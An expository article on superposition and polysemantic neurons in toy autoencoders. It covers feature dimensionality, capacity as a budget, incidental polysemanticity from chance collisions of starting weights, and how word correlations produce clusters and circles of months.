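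In the trained networks, the dimensionalities clustered at these fractions and a few others, such as 3/4 for four features arranged as a tetrahedron in three dimensions. Larger arrangements often split into smaller ones at right angles to each other. For example, five features in three dimensions formed a triangle in a plane and a pair pointing in opposite directions perpendicular to it. Three features therefore had a dimensionality of 2/3 and two had 1/2, rather than all five having 3/5. Features in different groups don't interfere with each other, so the split limits the reconstruction error when several features are active.

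Small differences between features distort these shapes, and larger differences can change them into other shapes. In a pentagon of features with a density of 0.05, making one feature rarer let the others move toward it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution changed abruptly to two opposite pairs, without the rare feature. Correlations between features also change the arrangement. Two of the researchers, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, later added that the shapes tend to be cleaner when more features have to fit in the space and when training runs longer.

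### Capacity as a budget

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, by researchers at Redwood Research and elsewhere, treats the same quantity as a budget that the network divides among its features. It defines the capacity of feature *i* as

*C*ᵢ = (*W*ᵢ·*W*ᵢ)² / Σⱼ(*W*ᵢ·*W*ⱼ)².

This equals *D*ᵢ, because multiplying the numerator and denominator of *D*ᵢ by |*W*ᵢ|² turns the numerator into |*W*ᵢ|⁴, or (*W*ᵢ·*W*ᵢ)², and each term in the denominator into (*W*ᵢ·*W*ⱼ)². The paper proves that the capacities of all features add up to at most the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues had noticed in their experiments that the total roughly equals that number when the features are packed efficiently. In a comment published with their paper, Fred Zhang of UC Berkeley traced this to leverage scores, which measure how much each row contributes to a matrix and always add up to the matrix's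 rank.

If a little of the network's limited capacity lowers the loss more when it goes to feature A than when it goes to feature B, the network can improve by moving some from B to A. At the optimum, a little more capacity must therefore lower the loss at the same rate for every feature with a capacity between 0 and 1. A feature can have the full capacity of 1 if even the last small amount lowers the loss at this rate or faster, and it gets none if even the first small amount would lower the loss more slowly.

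Whether features share dimensions depends on whether extra capacity has diminishing returns. If each increase in capacity helps less than the one before, it makes sense to spread capacity over several features. If each increase helps more, it's better to give some features a whole dimension and drop the others. In the paper's toy models, sparse features have diminishing returns and dense features have increasing ones. The rule assumes only that extra capacity never raises the loss and that, for any division of capacity within the budget, there is a weight matrix that produces it.

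The paper works out a full example by replacing the ReLU with squaring and changing the task. The network has to output the sum of *v*ᵢ*x*ᵢ² over all features, where *v*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*. This would be easy with one neuron per feature, but the network has fewer neurons than features. The features now have an average of zero and a variance of 1. The loss depends on their kurtosis, the average fourth power divided by the square of the variance, which is high when a feature is usually zero and occasionally large. For features that are evenly spread around zero when active, the kurtosis is 1.8/*p*, where *p* is the density. The paper shows that features share capacity only if the kurtosis is above 3, which here means a density below 0.6.

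In an example with two features and one neuron, a density of 0.1 makes the kurtosis 18. If both features are equally important, the formula gives each a capacity of 0.5. If one is twice as important as the other, it gets 0.71 and the other gets 0.29. If one is at least 8.5 times as important, it gets all the capacity.

In the ReLU autoencoder, by contrast, capacity stays near 1/2 over a large part of the chart, because the features form opposite pairs. The geometry also differs. The paper proves that any weight matrix that uses all its available capacity divides the features into blocks at right angles to each other, so features interfere only with others in the same block. The ReLU autoencoder often forms many small blocks, such as pairs and triangles, while the squaring network puts all the features that share capacity into one large block.

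The difference matters for interpretability because, with small blocks, you could rotate the axes so that each coordinate mixed only a few features. With one large block, each coordinate can mix many features however you rotate the axes.

Squaring may not fully explain the difference, because the tasks differ too. One network reconstructs its inputs, while the other computes a single number from them. When the researchers used a ReLU or a GELU (a smoothed version of the ReLU) in their own task, the chart kept its general shape, so the task seems to matter at least as much as the activation function. The charts also differed for very important features. With six features in three dimensions, the autoencoder sometimes made a feature share dimensions even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others, and the computing network never did. These differences make the detailed geometry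 a poor guide to other networks, but in both designs sparse features share dimensions and dense ones don't.

### Ten thousand features

Real networks presumably have far more than 400 features. *Emergent phases of superposition* trained the ReLU autoencoder on 10,000 equally important features, with an average of 50 active at a time, and varied the number of dimensions. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with weight vectors of normal length and one with weight vectors of almost zero length. As the networks got wider, more features moved into the first group, and above a critical width the network represented all 10,000. Even the narrow networks represented more features than they had dimensions.

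The critical width grows in proportion to *E* log(*n*/*E*), where *E* is the average number of active features. By this formula, doubling *E* from 50 to 100 would raise the critical width by about three quarters. The formula has the same form as a classical result in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from a small number of measurements. When some features were more frequent than others, the networks represented the frequent ones first and needed more width to represent all the features.

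When all features are identical, the data can't determine which ones a narrow network drops. That must depend on the random starting weights or the random order of the training examples. So even here, where density and width determine how many features the network stores, chance affects which ones it stores.

### Superposition without neurons

The basic autoencoder demonstrates superposition but not polysemantic neurons, because its middle layer has no privileged basis. Multiplying *W* by any orthogonal matrix rotates that layer but leaves *W*ᵀ*W* unchanged, so every output stays the same. If the network stores four features in two dimensions as two opposite pairs, each coordinate may respond to two features or to all four, depending only on the rotation.

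To get real neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the middle layer:

*h* = ReLU(*Wx*)

*x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

The networks had five neurons for ten features, with each feature 0.75 times as important as the one before. They were hard to train, so for each density the researchers trained 1,000 and examined the one with the lowest loss.

| Density | Monosemantic neurons | Polysemantic neurons | How the polysemantic neurons divide the features |
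|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and above | 5 | 0 | – |
| about 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2 | three features in two neurons |
| 0.15 | 2 | 3 | five features in three neurons |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4 | six features in four neurons |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 5 | eight features in five neurons |
| 0.04 and below | 0 | 5 | each feature uses a different pair of neurons |

The last arrangement fits exactly because five neurons form ten pairs. At several densities, the same network has both clean and mixed neurons, and the clean ones represent the most important features.

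The researchers themselves pointed out a serious weakness in this design. The task is still to copy the input, so the ReLU in the middle layer is only an obstacle. If the middle layer has a bias, training makes it large enough to keep every neuron positive, and the ReLU then has no effect. Without a bias, a network with enough features can still bypass the ReLU by using the average of many features in place of the bias. The table therefore describes a network that uses its ReLU neurons only because it cannot bypass them.

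### Neurons with something to compute

To give the neurons a purpose, Elhage and colleagues changed the task from copying each feature to computing its absolute value. The features could now be negative, with active values between −1 and 1. A network can compute an absolute value from two ReLU neurons:

|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

Each feature needs two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values. The network had separate weights for its two layers, so it could combine the neurons in any way. With three features and six neurons, which is exactly enough, it learned the standard solution, in which each feature has two neurons that respond only to it.

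The main experiment used 100 features and 40 neurons, with each feature 0.8 times as important as the one before. Forty neurons are enough to compute 20 absolute values cleanly. At densities of 1 and 0.3, every neuron was monosemantic. At 0.1, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.03, a small number were highly polysemantic and represented features of low importance. Polysemanticity spread further at 0.01 and 0.003, and at 0.001 all 40 neurons were highly polysemantic. The researchers judged how polysemantic the neurons were by eye, from charts of each neuron's weights, so the trend is more reliable than any exact boundary. They also caution against comparing losses across densities, because changing the density changes the task.

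*Toy Models of Superposition* explains how a shared neuron computes two absolute values in a network with only a little superposition. For example, the neuron might receive 2*x*₁ − ½*x*₂ and contribute half its activation to the first output and twice its activation to the second. If the second feature is −1 and the first is absent, the activation is 0.5. The second output gets the correct value of 1, and the first gets an unwanted 0.25. If the first feature is 1 and the second is absent, the activation is 2. The first output gets the correct value of 1, but the second gets 4 instead of 0.

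The network corrects this large error with another neuron, which responds to the first feature and strongly lowers the second output. The total falls below zero, and the final ReLU turns it into the correct 0. When both features are active, however, the network may fail to reconstruct the second one. This arrangement favors one feature over the other, which is worthwhile if the two rarely occur together.

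Many neurons in these networks had one feature with a large weight and one or more others with small weights. If a researcher looked only at the inputs that activate such a neuron most, nearly all of them would contain the main feature, and the neuron would look monosemantic. The other features would show up only among weaker activations.

### Sparsity and a shortage of dimensions are sufficient

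The features were independent and known in advance, so neither correlations between them nor an overlooked common property can explain the mixed neurons. The ReLU in the middle layer also made the neurons a privileged basis, so the mixing isn't just the result of an arbitrary choice of axes.

Bad luck in training is harder to exclude, since a polysemantic neuron could be a mistake that training failed to correct. The selection from 1,000 networks is evidence against this. If clean neurons had been better at low densities, the best of the 1,000 networks should have had them, unless training almost never found such a solution. In the two-feature calculation, which involves no training, storing both features at a density of 0.1 reduces the loss to about a ninth of what it would be with one feature dropped.

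Sparse features and a shortage of dimensions are therefore enough to produce polysemantic neurons in a network with nonlinear neurons. The shortage is relative to the number of useful features, so a large network could have one too. But the experiments don't show that a shortage is necessary. The only absolute-value network with enough neurons for all its features had no polysemantic neurons, but it had just three features.

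## Polysemantic neurons when there are neurons to spare

Elhage and colleagues produced polysemantic neurons by giving a network too few neurons for its features. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues produced them in a network with enough neurons for every feature, and called the effect incidental polysemanticity. Their preliminary report, the forum post *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism in detail.

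### A network with room for every feature

The network is the ReLU autoencoder without its biases:

*x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx*)

The model has *n* features and *m* neurons, with *m* at least as large as *n*. As before, both layers use the same matrix (tied weights). Each training input has exactly one active feature, at strength 1. The loss also includes an L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the absolute activations in the middle layer.

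If only feature *i* is active, the activations of the middle layer are the components of its direction *W*ᵢ. With *W*ᵢₖ for the component on neuron *k*, the loss is

Σᵢ [ (1 − |*W*ᵢ|²)² + Σⱼ ReLU(*W*ᵢ·*W*ⱼ)² + λ Σₖ |*W*ᵢₖ| ],

where *j* runs over all features other than *i*. The first two terms are feature benefit and interference, in the form they take in the earlier autoencoder when one feature is active. The terms for inputs with several active features are gone, and the penalty is new.

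Reconstruction is perfect if every direction has length 1 and no two directions overlap positively. One way to do this is to give each feature its own neuron. Another is to put two features on each neuron, with weights of 1 and −1, which works because the output ReLU removes the negative overlap. With 256 features, the first arrangement uses 256 neurons and the second uses 128. Both have the same penalty because each feature has a total absolute weight of 1, and any mixture of the two arrangements is just as good.

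A polysemantic neuron in this network is therefore not a sign that training stopped short of the optimum.

### What the penalty does

A reader of the forum post asked why the penalty was needed, since sharing a neuron doesn't increase the loss with or without it. The researchers replied that the penalty gives the middle layer a privileged basis. Without it, every neuron would have some weight for every feature, but this would mean little.

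A direction of length 1 has absolute weights that add up to 31.6 if it is spread evenly over 1,000 neurons, and 1 if it lies on a single neuron. The penalty therefore favors putting each feature on one neuron, but it doesn't affect which neuron, or whether another feature is already there.

### From many small weights to one large one

The weights start as random numbers with an average of zero and a typical size of about 1/√*m*, so each feature's direction begins with a length near 1, spread over all the neurons. Leaving out a constant factor, training then changes the direction of feature *i* at the rate

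(1 − |*W*ᵢ|²)*W*ᵢ − Σⱼ ReLU(*W*ᵢ·*W*ⱼ)*W*ⱼ − λ sign(*W*ᵢ).

The first term lengthens the direction until its length is 1. The second pushes it away from directions it overlaps with. The third moves every nonzero weight toward zero at the same speed.

Interference matters little at first if there are plenty of neurons, because random directions in a large space barely overlap, and training quickly shrinks the positive overlaps that do exist. Ignoring it, the size of a single weight changes at the rate

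(1 − |*W*ᵢ|²)|*W*ᵢₖ| − λ.

The growth is proportional to the weight, while the penalty subtracts a fixed amount, so weights above the threshold θ = λ/(1 − |*W*ᵢ|²) grow and weights below it shrink. If λ is 0.01 and 1 − |*W*ᵢ|² is 0.1, the threshold is 0.1. A weight of 0.12 grows at a rate of 0.002, and a weight of 0.08 shrinks at the same rate.

The threshold rises as weights disappear, because the penalty pulls less on a feature's total length when fewer weights are left. The length then moves closer to 1, and 1 − |*W*ᵢ|² gets smaller. The threshold stays near the typical size of the remaining weights, which is about 0.1 when there are 100 and about 0.5 when there are four, so some weights are always below it until only one is left.

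This process also widens the differences between a feature's remaining weights without changing their order. The weight that was largest at the start survives, even if it was largest by only a tiny margin. The forum post calls this a winner-take-all dynamic. It takes roughly 1/λ of training time, so halving the penalty doubles the time but doesn't change the outcome.

### When two features land on the same neuron

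Two features can have their largest starting weight on the same neuron. The outcome then depends on the signs of the two weights.

If the two weights have opposite signs, their product is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero and neither feature affects the other. One weight keeps moving toward 1 and the other toward −1, and the neuron ends up polysemantic. The forum post calls this a benign collision because it doesn't increase the loss.

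When the two weights have the same sign, their overlap is positive and interference pushes both toward zero. If they are 0.6 and 0.3, interference reduces the first at a rate of 0.6 × 0.3² = 0.054 and the second at a rate of 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.108, so the smaller weight shrinks faster. One or both weights soon reach zero, and a feature that loses its weight on this neuron has to settle on another where it still has some.

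The expected number of collisions can be calculated as in the birthday problem. Any two features have a 1 in *m* chance of starting with their largest weight on the same neuron, and there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number is about *n*(*n* − 1)/(2*m*). For 100 features and 1,000 neurons, that is 4,950/1,000, or about 5, even though 900 of the neurons are not needed. In half of these collisions, the two weights should have opposite signs and the collision should persist, which leaves two or three polysemantic neurons.

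For larger numbers, the prediction is close to *n*²/4*m*. The researchers tested it by training networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons fell in proportion to 1/*m*, as predicted, and the factor of 1/4 was also fairly accurate. They added in the comments that every weight ended up at 0 or close to 1 or −1, so the mixed neurons were not a sign of features lying at an angle to the axes. If every feature ends up on one neuron, the formula gives these numbers for 256 features:

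| Neurons | Neurons with two features | Share of features on a shared neuron | Neurons with no feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 50% | 64 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 12.5% | 784 |
| 4,096 | 4 | 3% | 3,844 |

In the last row, four neurons have two features each while thousands have none.

A network is no longer short of dimensions once it has as many neurons as features, but it needs far more neurons to avoid chance pairs. Getting the expected number of these pairs below one takes more than *n*²/4 neurons for *n* features, which is about 16,000 neurons for 256 features and 25 million for 10,000.

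The theory behind these numbers gives strong guarantees for how a feature's weights become sparse when interference is ignored, but not for how interference changes that process. For example, interference might push a feature off one neuron and onto another that already represents a different feature. The agreement with the trained networks suggests that such effects matter little for the total.

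### Noise in place of a penalty

L1 penalties on activations are uncommon in ordinary training, which the forum post lists among the model's limitations. Lecomte and colleagues report in their paper that noise in the neurons can also lead to incidental polysemanticity.

Noise can favor placing a feature on a single neuron if the noise's distribution changes under rotation. Suppose every neuron's activation is off by exactly 0.1, upward or downward at random. The reading error for a feature on one neuron is then always 0.1. For a feature spread evenly over 100 neurons, the error is the sum of 100 small independent errors. Its typical size is also 0.1, but it is sometimes 0.2 and occasionally 0.3. If the loss penalizes large errors heavily enough, training can lower it by concentrating the feature on one neuron.

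*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes another way noise could have this effect. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, can lead a network to store the same feature redundantly. The copies then share neurons that might otherwise have represented one feature each. In that case, the main cause of the polysemanticity would be protection against noise rather than the starting weights.

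### What if features occur together?

The reader who asked about the penalty also guessed that the result was very sensitive to the training data, in which features never occur together. If each feature were switched on independently, as in the original toy model, some inputs would contain both features of a pair. The reader predicted that polysemanticity would then fall a lot, probably to zero if the features were frequent enough and training ran long enough.

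When features can occur together and there are enough neurons, the best arrangement gives each feature its own neuron. If two features share a neuron with opposite signs and both are present at strength 1, they cancel, so the neuron's activation and both outputs are 0. On separate neurons, both features would come out correctly. Incidental polysemanticity did not increase the loss when shared and separate neurons worked equally well, but here separate neurons work better.

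But they are only slightly better if the features are sparse. If active values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the earlier two-feature example, sharing a neuron adds *p*²/3 to the expected loss. At a density of 0.01 this is about 0.00003, a hundredth of the loss from always outputting zero for one of the features. This fits the researchers' reply. They granted that the assumption matters but thought it fairly realistic, because most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together, and they expected the winner-take-all dynamic to dominate most of the time.

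The penalty can also keep two features on the same neuron once they have settled there. Suppose a small change gives one of them a weight of ε on an idle neuron. The penalty rises by about λε whenever that feature is active, while the squared error on inputs with both features falls only from 2 to about 2 − 2ε². For a small enough ε, the added penalty outweighs the improvement at any density, and training pushes the new weight back to zero. Co-occurrence would therefore have to separate the features earlier, while both still have weights on several neurons, or random fluctuations in training would have to make ε large enough for the improvement to exceed the added penalty. The fluctuation needed is smaller when the two features occur together more often or the penalty is weaker.

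Only an experiment can show how much polysemanticity would remain. The reader wished the model had a setting for how often features occur together, and the researchers agreed that this would be good to test, but the discussion went no further.

A theoretical result on sparse autoencoders suggests that the answer may not be a simple decline. According to *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026), polysemantic units arise in these networks when two features are often active together, whether or not they are positively correlated. The networks must reconstruct accurately while keeping activity low, and a unit that represents both features saves an activation each time both are present. Sparse autoencoders differ in that they decompose the activations of another network. But they also have to keep activations sparse, and in them frequent joint activity mixes features instead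 of separating them.

The polysemantic neurons in this model are unlike the well-known ones, which I think is a more serious limit on how widely the mechanism applies.

One feature gives a positive activation and the other a negative one, and the output ReLU separates them by sign. A neuron that has its own ReLU can't have a negative activation, so two features can't share it in this way. Neuron 4e:55 responds to cats and cars with the same sign, which in this model would have pushed the two features onto separate neurons. According to the forum post, sharing can also be harmless if two features never occur in the same context, because later layers can use the context to determine which one is present. A commenter suggested repeating the experiment with an activation function in the middle layer and more neurons than features, which would match real neurons more closely.

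### Telling the causes apart

Two small autoencoders with nearly the same design can thus both produce polysemantic neurons, one because it has too few neurons and the other because of its starting weights. So a real network with polysemantic neurons doesn't necessarily have too few neurons, and a network with plenty of neurons may still have polysemantic ones.

Trained weights don't always show why a neuron is polysemantic. A pair of features with weights of 1 and −1 on one neuron looks the same whether the network had too few neurons to separate them or paired them by chance. In the toy model, idle neurons show that the network had room to separate them. In a real network, a neuron that seems idle may respond to something too rare to appear in the test data. Shi and colleagues point out that a list of what each neuron responds to doesn't show how many features a layer has or how their directions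 are arranged. Demonstrating superposition would require recovering more features than the layer has dimensions.

The way features share neurons may sometimes be a clue to why they share them. In one of the cramped networks of Elhage and colleagues, three features shared two neurons in a kind of binary code, so both neurons were needed to tell which feature was present. Chance collisions under an L1 penalty leave each feature on a single neuron. But a cramped network can also form simple opposite pairs, so only the more complicated codes would help identify the cause.

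Adding neurons is a more direct test. If a shortage is the cause, polysemanticity should disappear once the layer is as wide as the number of useful features. If chance is the cause, each doubling of the width should halve the number of polysemantic neurons, with no width at which they suddenly vanish. But a wider real network may also represent more features, so a shortage could ease gradually, and polysemanticity might decline in much the same way under either cause.

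Retraining with a new random seed tests whether the same pairs of features share neurons again. Under the chance mechanism, the probability that a particular pair shares a neuron is about 1 in 2*m*, or 1 in 2,000 for a layer of 1,000 neurons, so almost none of the pairs from one training run should reappear in the next. If many did, chance could not be the main explanation for them. But new pairs in every run would not rule out a shortage of neurons, because a network with too few neurons also has to pair features, and if the features are interchangeable, the starting weights may determine which ones share.

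Saved starting weights would allow a sharper test. The winner-take-all account predicts that a feature usually ends up on the neuron where it had its largest weight at the start, so one could try to predict before training which neurons will become polysemantic. In a real network, this would require knowing the features and tracing them back through several untrained layers. The forum post leaves open whether the trained network alone is enough to tell the two kinds apart or one also needs to know what happened during training.

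It also proposes a way to remove the polysemanticity, which could serve as a test of its cause. The method is to copy a neuron that has two features, halve the outgoing weights of both copies so that later layers receive the same total, add a little noise to the incoming weights, and train a bit longer. If the two features shared the neuron only by chance, each copy might take over one of them. A clean split would still be ambiguous in a network with too few neurons for its features, because the copy adds a neuron and so slightly eases the shortage.

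None of these tests has settled what causes polysemanticity in a real network. Shi and colleagues write in their September 2026 survey that nobody has measured how much each proposed cause contributes to it in a trained model.

The closest evidence comes from *Signal in the Noise*, in which Gong, Lai and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, for pairs of features that have unrelated meanings but interfere with each other. Some of the interference patterns appeared in both models, and interventions based on them also affected other models. The researchers conclude that superposition in large language models "is NOT random".

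This is good evidence that the shared patterns aren't due to pure chance. The two models started from different random weights, and their differences in architecture and training make a coincidence even less likely. But *Signal in the Noise* focuses on patterns the models share, so it can't show how much of all polysemanticity is due to chance. The patterns also involve features found by sparse autoencoders, so they may not correspond to pairs of features on a single neuron.

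Recurrence also does not show that a shortage of dimensions is responsible. Two models might mix the same features because those features are related in the data in ways people don't notice, and the researchers themselves describe stable associations that are not fully intelligible. In language models, the shared element may simply be a word with two meanings, which would recur with any random seed. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* notes that earlier work on the causes of polysemanticity, including the study by Lecomte and colleagues, did not check for this.

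## A small autoencoder trained on real word statistics

In the toy models so far, features mostly occurred independently or never together. In real text, some words, such as "Christmas" and "December", appear near each other far more often than chance would produce. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, keeps the ReLU autoencoder but trains it on the words that occur together in real text.

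### Earlier experiments with correlated features

Elhage and colleagues had already dropped the assumption that features are independent in a few small experiments, where they grouped features into sets. In a correlated set, the features were either all active or all absent, although their strengths still varied independently. In an anticorrelated set, only one feature could be active at a time.

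With enough room, the networks stored correlated features at right angles. With less room, they stored them in similar directions, so the overlaps were positive. When even that didn't fit, they merged the features, keeping only the sum of two features *a* and *b* and losing the difference. Anticorrelated features tended to get negative overlaps, which the output ReLU removes.

One experiment stored three pairs of correlated features in two dimensions. When the features were very sparse, their six directions formed a hexagon, with the features in each pair side by side. As the features became less sparse, those in each pair merged, and when they were very dense, the network learned the same solution as principal component analysis. Elhage and colleagues took this as a hint that principal component analysis and superposition are complementary strategies, with correlation favoring the first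 and sparsity the second.

They also found that correlations strongly influence which features are grouped together. The same groupings may therefore recur in separately trained networks, which makes comparing those networks an unreliable way to find polysemantic neurons.

These sets were much simpler than text. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* points out that all the principal components in that setup carry a lot of variance, so compression leaves the members of a pair indistinguishable. In text, thousands of words follow a smaller number of shared patterns, and each word follows them to a different degree.

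### Words as features

The data come from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The vocabulary is the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding prepositions and other very common words such as "the". Each sample covers 20 consecutive records (lines or paragraphs) and is a list of 10,000 zeros and ones, where a one means that the word occurs somewhere in those records. There are 1,621,198 samples for training and 180,133 for validation.

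The features are words, and their frequencies and correlations come from the text. The autoencoder is the same as before, except that errors on all words count equally.

Because the samples are all the runs of 20 consecutive records, neighboring samples share 19 records. If the researchers split the samples into training and validation sets at random, most validation samples had near-copies in the training set, and the validation scores look better than they should. The overlap matters less for the arrangement of the words, since a repeat on another corpus, OpenWebText, with non-overlapping blocks of ten records also produced clusters of related words and a circle of weekdays.

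### When interference helps

The network's output for word *i* is

*x′*ᵢ = ReLU(|*W*ᵢ|²*x*ᵢ + Σⱼ (*W*ᵢ·*W*ⱼ)*x*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ),

where *j* runs over all the other words. The first term is the signal from the word itself, and the sum is the interference from the other words. If words occur independently, the interference carries no information about whether word *i* is present. If they are correlated, it does.

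Suppose the direction for "Christmas" has a squared length of 0.6 and an inner product of 0.4 with the direction for "December". The output for "Christmas" should be 1 when the word is present and 0 when it isn't.

| Words present | Output for "Christmas" without a bias | With a bias of −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| both | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| only "Christmas" | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| only "December" | 0.4 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

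Without a bias, the overlap corrects the output for "Christmas" when both words are present but produces a false reading of 0.4 when only "December" is. If the two directions were at right angles, this output would be 0.6 whenever "Christmas" occurred. Relative to that case, the overlap lowers the squared error by 0.16 on each sample with both words and raises it by 0.16 on each sample with "December" alone. The overlap therefore reduces the total error if "December" occurs more often with "Christmas" than without it, which is almost never true of rare, independent words.

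Real text often doesn't meet this condition either, since most mentions of December have nothing to do with Christmas. A bias of −0.4 removes the false reading, but it also removes everything gained from the overlap. With just these two words, the network would perform better if it represented them without overlap.

The arrangement helps when several related words contribute. If "Day" also has an inner product of 0.4 with "Christmas", the output with all three words present is 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.4 = 1. The bias now works as a threshold, so one related word on its own has no effect, but two count as evidence for "Christmas". "December" and "Day" without "Christmas" would give a false reading of 0.4, so this works only if that combination is uncommon.

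In the trained network, "Christmas" alone gave an output of about 0.2, which happens to match the invented example. Words such as "December" and "Day" brought the output closer to 1. Interference improved the output in 81% of the validation samples that contained "Christmas".

### Smaller weights

The simplest case of helpful interference is a pair of words that always occur together. One dimension is enough for both if their vectors point the same way and each has a length of 0.71. Each output then receives 0.5 from its own word and 0.5 from the other, so both outputs are 1.

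The squared lengths in this solution add up to 1. If each word had its own dimension and a length of 1, they would add up to 2.

The same holds for larger vocabularies. If the occurrences of *d* words vary in only *m* independent ways, a linear network with *m* dimensions can reconstruct them exactly by projecting the data onto those *m* directions, while the bias accounts for each word's average. The squared lengths of the network's weight vectors then add up to *m*. Interference from the other words supplies the part of each word's signal that its shortened weight vector leaves out. Filtering out the interference with a ReLU instead requires each weight vector to have a length of about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about *d*.

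With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the two sums of squared weights are 10,000 and 200. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every training step, works much like a penalty on this sum, so it favors the smaller one. The ratio between the sums is larger when the bottleneck is tighter. It is 50 with 200 dimensions and 12.5 with 800.

Smaller weights increase the error on real text because its correlations only roughly fit a small number of patterns. A pure projection misses whatever is specific to a single word and produces false readings. A network can combine the two methods by arranging words according to their correlations and using the ReLU and a negative bias to remove much of the remaining error.

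### Twelve artificial months

To see when a network uses each method, the researchers first trained one on 12 synthetic features that mimic the months. They generated each sample by picking a point on a circle and making nearby features more likely to be active, so neighbors on the circle often occurred together and opposites rarely did.

The linear network kept the directions along which the data varied most, so with few dimensions its weights followed the circle. The ReLU network did the same with fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it stored the features as opposite pairs instead. With 12 dimensions, every feature could have a direction at right angles to the others, and the circle disappeared from the weights.

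Twelve features need six dimensions to form opposite pairs without positive overlaps, which probably explains where the change occurs. With fewer dimensions, some positive overlaps are unavoidable, and the network learns to place them between features that occur together.

The pairs also follow the data and not just chance, because the network matches features that rarely occur together.

### Ten thousand words

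The network trained on Wikipedia text showed a similar progression. With 200 dimensions, related words had similar directions and formed clear clusters, such as verbs, proper names and sports. Medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology formed smaller groups within the science cluster. The clusters weakened as the network grew to 800 dimensions and came back when the researchers added weight decay, as expected from the argument about weights.

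The evidence for the clusters consists of maps drawn with UMAP, a method that flattens high-dimensional points into a plane while trying to keep neighbors together. A language model proposed the categories for coloring the words, and the researchers corrected them by hand. Two other mapping methods also showed clusters, so they aren't an artifact of UMAP alone.

A network with 1,000 dimensions placed the twelve months in a circle, in calendar order. In the text, "January" occurs more often with "February" and "December" than with "August". Principal component analysis of the raw data for the 12 words gives the same circle, so it exists before any network is trained. The vectors for "Christmas" and "summer" point toward the months they occur with. If a sample mentions all twelve months, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel.

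The circle shows the months only in the plane where they vary most. A linear decoder recovered the months with an *R*² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Two dimensions couldn't hold that much information about 12 words that can each be present or absent, so the months must also differ in other dimensions.

Other groups of words lost their structure at different network sizes. As the network grew, the months moved toward right angles before the first ten Roman numerals did. The researchers say this is partly because the months are more common and so get more of the network's capacity.

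The autoencoder relies almost entirely on context to reconstruct "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members. When one of these words is the only input, its *R*² is near zero, but on real samples it is above 0.5. Words like "barometric" improved the output for "mbar", a unit of air pressure, in every validation sample that contained "mbar".

Words that the network barely reconstructed, with an *R*² below 0.3, still formed clusters of related meanings. A meaningful arrangement is therefore weak evidence that a network has stored each word accurately.

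At 800 dimensions, with an *R*² of 0.5 as the threshold, a linear decoder recovered the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 required a nonlinear one. Most of the words the network recovered therefore still depended on the ReLU, even if related words helped with many of them. The remaining words, about 5,400, presumably missed the threshold with either decoder.

I wouldn't attribute the split between those 522 words and the rest to correlation alone, because frequent features also get their own dimensions in the independent-feature model. Lengthening the samples doesn't separate the two explanations, since it both strengthens the shared patterns and increases the number of words present. A better control would shuffle each word's occurrences among the samples, which keeps its frequency but destroys its correlations with other words. The clusters would have to disappear, since nothing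 else in these data distinguishes a verb from a sport, but the most frequent words might remain easy to recover.

### Circles in language models

Language models contain similar structures. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to find weekdays and months arranged in order around circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that the usual account of superposition doesn't explain such circles. If features overlapped only because space is limited, Tuesday would not need to lie between Monday and Wednesday.

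The bag-of-words network shows that superposition can produce ordered circles if the features are correlated in the right way. A review published with the Apollo post anticipates the objection that allowing correlations is "giving the entire game away", because the full set of correlations nearly determines the arrangement. The objection is fair for the months, whose circle was already in the data. Correlations still explain why the network has a circle, but the explanation then lies mostly in how people write about months.

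It is harder to establish whether the circles in language models have the same origin. GPT-2 has them but can't use them for calendar arithmetic. Engels and colleagues found that it correctly answered 8 of 49 questions like "two days from Monday", about what guessing would give. This is what we would expect if GPT-2's circles were inherited from word statistics.

Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 questions correctly. When the researchers moved its internal representation of the day to another point on the circle and averaged out the rest, its answer shifted toward the new day. In the early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole layer's activations. So Mistral seems to use the circle for arithmetic, which a network that only reproduces word lists can't do. The circle could still have come from correlations in the text before the model learned to use it.

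Circles can also form without any correlations. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, where the count starts again at zero after 112. No pair of numbers occurred together more often than any other, yet the network arranged the numbers in circles because it computed with sines and cosines. A similar network learned the directions between pairs of American cities, and its representations contained a map of the cities. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the map coordinates, and to 22% when they removed only those coordinates.

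The paper calls a feature value-coding if it represents a quantity, such as a sine or a longitude, and presence-coding if it indicates whether something is present. This distinction gives a way to test what a circle of features represents. If the circle represents a continuous quantity, positions all the way around it should be meaningful, whereas the positions between the points of a circle made of presence-coding features need not mean anything.

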